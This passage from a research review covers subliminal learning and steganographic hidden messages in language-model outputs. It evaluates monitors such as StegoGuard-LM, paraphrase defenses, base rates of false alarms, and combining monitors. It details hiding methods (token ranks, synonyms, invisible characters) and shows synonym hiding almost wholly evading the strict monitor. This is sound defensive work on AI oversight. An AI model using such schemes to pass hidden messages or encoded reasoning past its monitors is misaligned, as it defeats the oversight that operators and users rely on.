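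*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) provides stronger evidence that simple frequencies can carry the trait. The researchers counted how often each number came first in the teacher's responses, then drew every number in new sequences at random from those frequencies. In one small model, these artificial sequences reproduced about 92% of the effect of the real ones. A two-sample test comparing first numbers with those in clean output should be able to detect such a signal. Larger models may behave differently. According to Hadley and Gultepe, shuffling the numbers within each response eliminated the effect in the original experiments, even though shuffling doesn't change the overall frequencies.

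Hadley and Gultepe also examined the original model's activations while it processed the training data and found no trace of the animal. Gradients, which show how training on the data would push the activations, pointed towards the right animal in some cases, but only when the researchers had biased the teacher by adding a vector to its activations. This result was less clear in Llama than in Gemma. The method failed when they had only given the teacher an instruction. The researchers also had a list of known animal vectors for comparison, which an operator searching for an unknown trait wouldn't have.

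Data attribution also uses gradients, to estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three versions on three models and answered "Not Reliably". Training a Qwen model on only the 10% of tokens with the highest scores produced the same preference for dogs as training on all of them. The method separated the data much less clearly for elephants. When the researchers ranked whole sequences instead of tokens, attribution hardly worked on OLMo-3-7B except for dogs.

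A better method for single tokens is to find the places where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. These "divergence tokens" make up about 10% of the data, and hiding them from the student largely prevents the trait from passing on. The method doesn't depend on what the numbers mean, so structural information can locate much of the signal. But it requires several comparison teachers with different traits, which an auditor who has only downloaded a dataset won't have. Zhao and Zhong's measurements similarly require the teacher both with and without its instruction. Attribution doesn't require extra teachers, but it does require a model that has already acquired the trait and a set of questions about it, so the auditor has to know what to look for.

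Testing the student model may be easier than testing its training data. In the reproduction study, a Qwen model gave valid answers to questions about its favourite animal roughly 99% of the time before training and after ordinary fine-tuning, but only about 50% of the time after training on a trait teacher's data. A two-sample test would detect a drop that large with a few dozen answers.

The student's activations can also reveal a change. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers had begun to represent unrelated images as closer to their teacher's trait. The shift was about the same whether the teacher loved the trait, hated it or had only thought about it, so it didn't show whether a student had learned to like the trait. But students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour 65% of the time, compared with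 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

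## What an alarm is worth in use

A test for changed behaviour gives an operator one verdict on a whole model, but a monitor for hidden messages has to judge every output, and each alarm requires a decision about an answer that someone is waiting for. Most studies report only a detection score. With StegoGuard-LM, the hybrid detector described at the start, Dimgba and Williams followed the same answers from the hiding of a message, through detection and rewriting, to what the receiver could still decode.

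### One monitor and three kinds of hidden message

Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, two models with about seven billion parameters each, wrote 160 clean answers on ten conversational and technical topics. The researchers then tried three ways of hiding a message in each answer. Token-rank hiding controls which of the model's eight most likely tokens appears at each position, so it can carry about one bit per token. Synonym hiding swaps a few words for agreed alternatives, such as "begin" for "start". The third method inserts invisible characters. One 67-token answer carried 67 bits in its token ranks but only two in its synonyms.

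Some answers had no suitable word to swap, so the main comparison uses the 104 answers in which all three methods worked. Including the clean originals, this makes 416 texts. The receiver could decode every message perfectly before any defence acted on it.

Two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, scored the texts. Ten of the detector's 17 features describe token probabilities under one of these models, and five compare the two models' scores. The other two are semantic features, which estimate whether the text answers the prompt and measure how similar the text is to a paraphrase of it. A logistic regression combined all 17, and the researchers always tested it on a topic missing from its training data. The character scanner could raise an alarm by itself.

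The ten probability features reached an AUROC of 0.8906 by themselves, and adding the other seven raised it only to 0.8968. Those seven were five cross-model features and two semantic ones, so the small gain doesn't isolate how much meaning helps in finding hidden messages. Dimgba and Williams also tested each group of features alone and in pairs, but even a poor result for the semantic features would be little evidence about meaning in general, because they are a weak test of it. For example, an answer about time management still answers the prompt after "crucial" becomes "important", so its relevance score should change little.

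Nobody tested whether a capable language model could detect hidden messages in these texts. It might have done well on token-rank hiding, since one published example contains odd spacing and capitalization, as in "pro Crastination" and "schedulING". Dimgba and Williams acknowledge that such oddities may have helped their own detector.

### What the average score conceals

With the character scanner included, the overall AUROC was 0.904. The table breaks this down by hiding method and shows what the monitor caught at a strict threshold, which flagged one of the 104 clean answers (0.96%).

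| Hiding method | AUROC | Caught at the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Token ranks | 0.986 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonyms | 0.725 | 1 of 104 |
| Invisible characters | 1.000 | 104 of 104 |

The overall figure is the mean of these three because the test contained equal numbers of each kind. If 90% of the messages had used synonyms and the rest had been split evenly, the same monitor would have scored 0.75.

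The AUROC for token ranks was excellent, but about half of the texts with messages hidden this way scored below the strict threshold. For synonyms, the monitor flagged one of 104 stegotexts and one of 104 clean answers, so an alarm at this threshold was no evidence of a synonym message. Changing a word or two leaves few statistical traces, and these messages contained only one to four bits, though a single bit was enough to pass on an applicant's nationality in the loan experiments.

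F1 scores can also mislead. The monitor's F1 was 0.893, but three quarters of the texts carried messages, so flagging every text would have scored 0.857. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting insider threats in a company, contains a more extreme case. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had an F1 of 0.80, but their false-positive rates were 2% and 81%. DeepSeek referred three people for investigation and Llama referred 41.

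### From detection to protection

If StegoGuard-LM's scanner finds suspicious characters, a program removes them. Otherwise, Gemma-2-2B rewrites the flagged answer with instructions to keep the meaning but change the wording and sentence structure. The table compares treating only flagged texts with treating every text. A message counts as broken if the receiver can no longer recover all of it.

| Policy | Token-rank messages broken | Synonym messages broken | Invisible messages broken | Clean answers altered |
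|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everything | 104 | 103 | 104 | 104 |
| Treat flagged texts, sensitive threshold | 104 | 72 | 104 | 35 |
| Treat flagged texts, strict threshold | 51 | 1 | 104 | 1 |

The rewriter broke 103 of 104 synonym messages when it received all of them, but only one when it received just the messages the strict monitor had flagged. A better rewriter would not have helped, because the other 103 messages never reached it. The sensitive threshold gave much better protection, but it also led the rewriter to alter about a third of the clean answers.

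"Broken" is a fairly weak standard, since part of a message might survive. When the decoder returned fragments of token-rank messages after an ordinary rewrite, about half of the bits were right, as expected by chance. A receiver with a different decoder might still recover more.

In a further test with 48 answers, a sender that could react to failed attempts got 12 messages through in the final round, compared with six for one that kept repeating itself. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Varying the rewrites at random gave no clear advantage. The detector had also trained on many of the same texts, so the test provides little evidence about new traffic.

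### What rewriting does to honest text

Dimgba and Williams measured an average similarity of 0.96 between clean answers and their rewrites in the 48-answer test. That figure is hard to interpret because the model that rewrote the answers also measured the similarity, and nobody checked whether the rewrites kept the facts.

Anwar and colleagues tested how paraphrasing affects decisions by rewording 2,000 loan summaries that contained no hidden signal, then having a model accept or reject the applicants. Aggressive paraphrasing lowered the model's accuracy from 67% to 59% on applicants it should have rejected, and raised it from 71% to 74% on those it should have accepted. The model became more lenient because the paraphrases had blurred or dropped exact figures, including high expenses that would have justified a rejection. In a separate check of 600 paraphrases, a language model found damaged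 content in 16% of the aggressive ones and 3% of the mild ones, but mild paraphrasing had left most of the hidden signals usable.

Paraphrasing can also test for encoded reasoning. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 this way. Testers collect correct reasoning from the model, paraphrase it, and train two copies of the base model, one on the originals and one on the paraphrases. If both copies do equally well, the original wording probably contained no useful code. Anwar and colleagues object that equal performance could also mean a code survived the paraphrasing. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have damaged ordinary reasoning.

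### When hidden messages are rare

Three quarters of the texts in the StegoGuard-LM test carried a hidden message. In real traffic the share, known as the base rate, is probably tiny. Suppose ten outputs in a million carry a message, and a monitor catches 50% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.96%, as StegoGuard-LM did at its strict threshold. For every million outputs, it will raise five true alarms and about 9,600 false ones.

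Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is true. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $d$ the share of messages caught and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$P(\text{message}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{5}{5+9{,}600}\approx 0.05\%$$

At a base rate of 8%, the same monitor's alarms would be true 82% of the time.

The estimate of 9,600 false alarms is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 104 clean answers. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.02% to 5.2%, or roughly 240 to 52,000 false alarms per million outputs. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be about five in a million. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's rate is this low, researchers would need about 600,000 clean outputs without a false alarm.

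The calculation also treats StegoGuard-LM as one monitor, although it contains two. If the ten messages used the three hiding methods equally often, about 3.3 of the five true alarms would come from the character scanner, which flagged none of the 160 clean answers in a separate test. The statistical detector would raise the other 1.7 and all the false alarms. An operator should therefore handle the two kinds of alarm separately. A scanner alarm in English text without emoji may deserve immediate attention, even though the average alarm deserves almost none.

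Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small network that records a million events a day, 20 of which belong to break-ins. If a detector catches all 20 and has a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of them, 58% of its alarms are still correct. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, only 2% of alarms are correct, even if the detector catches every break-in event. Axelsson expected that the person in charge would soon learn to ignore such alarms.

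After press reports that terrorists were hiding messages in online pictures, Provos and Honeyman (2001) searched for such messages in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*. Their detector raised no false alarms on about 1,500 photographs from a digital camera, but it flagged about 17,000 of two million images from eBay auctions. They used a cluster of 60 computers to try dictionary words as passwords on 15,000 of the flagged images and found no genuine message. Strong passwords could have protected some messages, but Provos and Honeyman thought it most likely that hardly anyone was using steganography. The test on camera photographs was probably so misleading because the auction images were often of much lower quality.

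Semantic monitors face the same problem. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that go rogue, compares a language-model judge with a monitor that matches fixed patterns. The judge caught 95% of rogue behaviour with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, while the pattern matcher caught 86% with a false-positive rate of 78%. At the benchmark's base rate of 8.1%, about 60% of the judge's alarms were true, compared with 9% of the pattern matcher's. At a base rate of ten in a million, the judge would raise about 56,000 false alarms and fewer than ten true ones per million cases.

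Nobody knows the base rate of hidden messages or encoded reasoning in deployed models. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical actions by AI agents, reports results for a base rate of 8%. That figure is the rate of malicious requests from users, and the paper uses it only as the closest available substitute for the rate of misbehaviour by models.

Monitors that look for behaviour shifts raise fewer false alarms because they make far fewer decisions. An operator who tests a model once a day with a false-positive rate of 1% can expect three or four false alarms a year.

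### Whether to block, rewrite, check again or wait

In the example, blocking every flagged output would stop five messages per million outputs and deny 9,600 people a legitimate answer. This is worthwhile only if a missed message does at least 1,920 times as much harm as a false alarm. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) analyzes a much less serious failure, in which a customer-service system drafts a wrong reply. It assumes that each missed error costs $50 and each false alarm $0.42, a ratio of 119. At that ratio, blocking would be worthwhile only if more than about one output in 6,200 carried a message.

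Blocking also requires the alarm to come in time. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested alarms that monitor a response while the model writes it. For the model Apertus, an alarm that tracked entropy separated failed responses from normal ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9999). It detected all 24 failures but gave early warning of only one. These failures weren't hidden messages, but the same problem would arise for any monitor that needs most of a text to classify it. The operator would have to hold back each answer until the model had finished, but chat users are used to reading answers as the model writes them.

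Rewriting an output, unlike blocking it, still gives the user an answer, so an operator may tolerate more false alarms, or rewrite everything and do without a detector. Rewriting everything would have broken nearly all the hidden messages in the StegoGuard-LM test. But if an aggressive paraphraser damaged 16% of a million outputs, as it did with the loan summaries, 160,000 people would receive a faulty text in order to stop ten messages. Removing invisible characters from all English prose does much less harm. Full rewriting makes more sense where a leak would be very harmful and small errors matter little, for example in a summary that leaves a secure network.

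Passing flagged outputs to a more careful monitor is less burdensome than either. The strict threshold in the example would forward fewer than 10,000 of a million outputs. If the second monitor cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 80% of the true ones, a person would have to examine about 100 outputs, four of which would carry messages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a version with two thresholds, which uses the probe's classification when the score is clearly low or high and calls a language model only for scores in between. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, a similar arrangement helped even when the language model was small and performed worse than the probe, which suggests that the two were using partly different evidence.

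The second monitor must be able to detect what the first one found. GPT-5-mini, which did not flag altered spaces as suspicious, would probably dismiss a space counter's true alarms along with the false ones unless its instructions described the scheme. Anwar and colleagues suggest screening with statistical tests that need little compute and using their steganographic gap for the cases that need closer examination. The gap suits this role because it doesn't depend on whether a text looks suspicious.

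*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) shows how much the first monitor's training matters. Its standard probe flagged 80% of clean texts that closely matched the attacks and 98% of harmless look-alikes. Training with matched clean examples and using a different classifier reduced these rates to 17% and 11%. In a simulation where 1% of the material contained an attack, the improved probe stopped 95% of successful attacks and the standard one stopped 79%, with about the same number of second checks. The simulation assumed that the second check never missed an attack, so a real system would do somewhat worse.

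An operator can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* recommends waiting-time policies for break-ins, because acting on every signal is too expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Small statistical differences add up over many texts from one sender, as Cachin's bound allows. Suppose the million outputs come from 10,000 accounts with 100 outputs each, and all ten hidden messages use token ranks and come from one account. If the operator investigates accounts with at least six alarms, it has about a 55% chance of finding the sender. It would also investigate about four innocent accounts, compared with 9,600 false alarms if it investigated every alarm.

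That calculation assumes that false alarms are spread randomly across accounts. But someone who asks for a poem in archaic English every day will repeatedly set off a perplexity monitor. Without a baseline for each kind of request, many of the accounts with the most alarms would belong to people with unusual tastes. Waiting for more alarms also lets the early messages through, so it is a poor response when a single leaked password could cause serious harm.

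### When two monitors are better than one

An operator with two monitors can flag an output if either one raises an alarm, which catches more messages, or only if both do, which reduces false alarms. The table gives the results for a million outputs with ten hidden messages, assuming that each monitor catches half of the messages, independently of the other, and has a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Rule | Messages caught, on average | False alarms, unrelated errors | False alarms, slightly related errors |
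|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 5 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Either monitor | 7.5 | 19,900 | 18,910 |
| Both monitors | 2.5 | 100 | 1,090 |

The last column assumes a correlation of 0.1 between the monitors' errors on clean outputs. If $f$ is the false-positive rate of each monitor and $\rho$ the correlation, the chance that both flag the same clean output is

$$f^2+\rho f(1-f)=0.0001+0.1\times0.0099=0.00109$$

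Even a correlation of 0.1 makes joint false alarms nearly 11 times as common as they would be if the monitors were independent. The poem in archaic English could easily cause one, since it would have both unusual function words and high perplexity. Two structural monitors that examine the same text may therefore provide much weaker evidence than two independent monitors would.

Requiring both alarms also makes sense only if both monitors can detect the same thing. A scanner for invisible characters and a semantic monitor for harmful advice will rarely flag the same output, because they have different targets. An operator who acted only when both raised an alarm would ignore nearly every true alarm from each. Either monitor should be able to raise an alarm alone, so each needs a false-positive rate low enough to be useful by itself.

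Whether catching more errors is worth the extra false alarms depends on how common errors are. In the customer-service example, *From Correlation to Cause* compares a monitor that reads a feature of the model's activations with a combination of that monitor and a noisy rule of thumb. The activation monitor alone gave the better tradeoff between missed errors and false alarms when 2% of replies contained errors, but flagging a reply if either monitor raised an alarm was better when 20% did.

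Monitors can disagree without complementing each other. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, tested 24 language models as monitors for code with hidden backdoors. The better monitors agreed with one another more because they tended to find the same backdoors. Weak monitors often disagreed because they made mistakes on different samples. The more skilled a panel's members were, the less the panel improved on its best member. On new data, no method of choosing a panel for its diversity beat the single best monitor.

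All of Jha's monitors were language models that read the same code, so the study doesn't show what would happen if one of them used another kind of evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) gives some reason to expect that this would help. It tested monitors that approve or block payments, and found that false evidence from one source misled only the monitors that read that source. A rule that required approvals based on at least two sources was as safe as the best rule that only counted votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%. One kind of attack could still defeat every rule for combining the language models. Adding a program that only compares a payment's fields with the records removed this weakness for the attacks in the study, because persuasive text has no effect on it.

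By analogy, a structural monitor should add most to a semantic one when it uses information the semantic monitor doesn't receive. This could be raw character codes, if the semantic monitor receives only cleaned text, or the probabilities recorded during sampling. Activations also qualify, although the payload probes failed against some models until researchers changed the test prompts. None of these studies combined a purely structural monitor with a capable semantic one to look for hidden messages, so the size of the benefit is unknown. An operator could estimate it by running both monitors on the same clean and altered outputs and counting how often they make the same mistakes.
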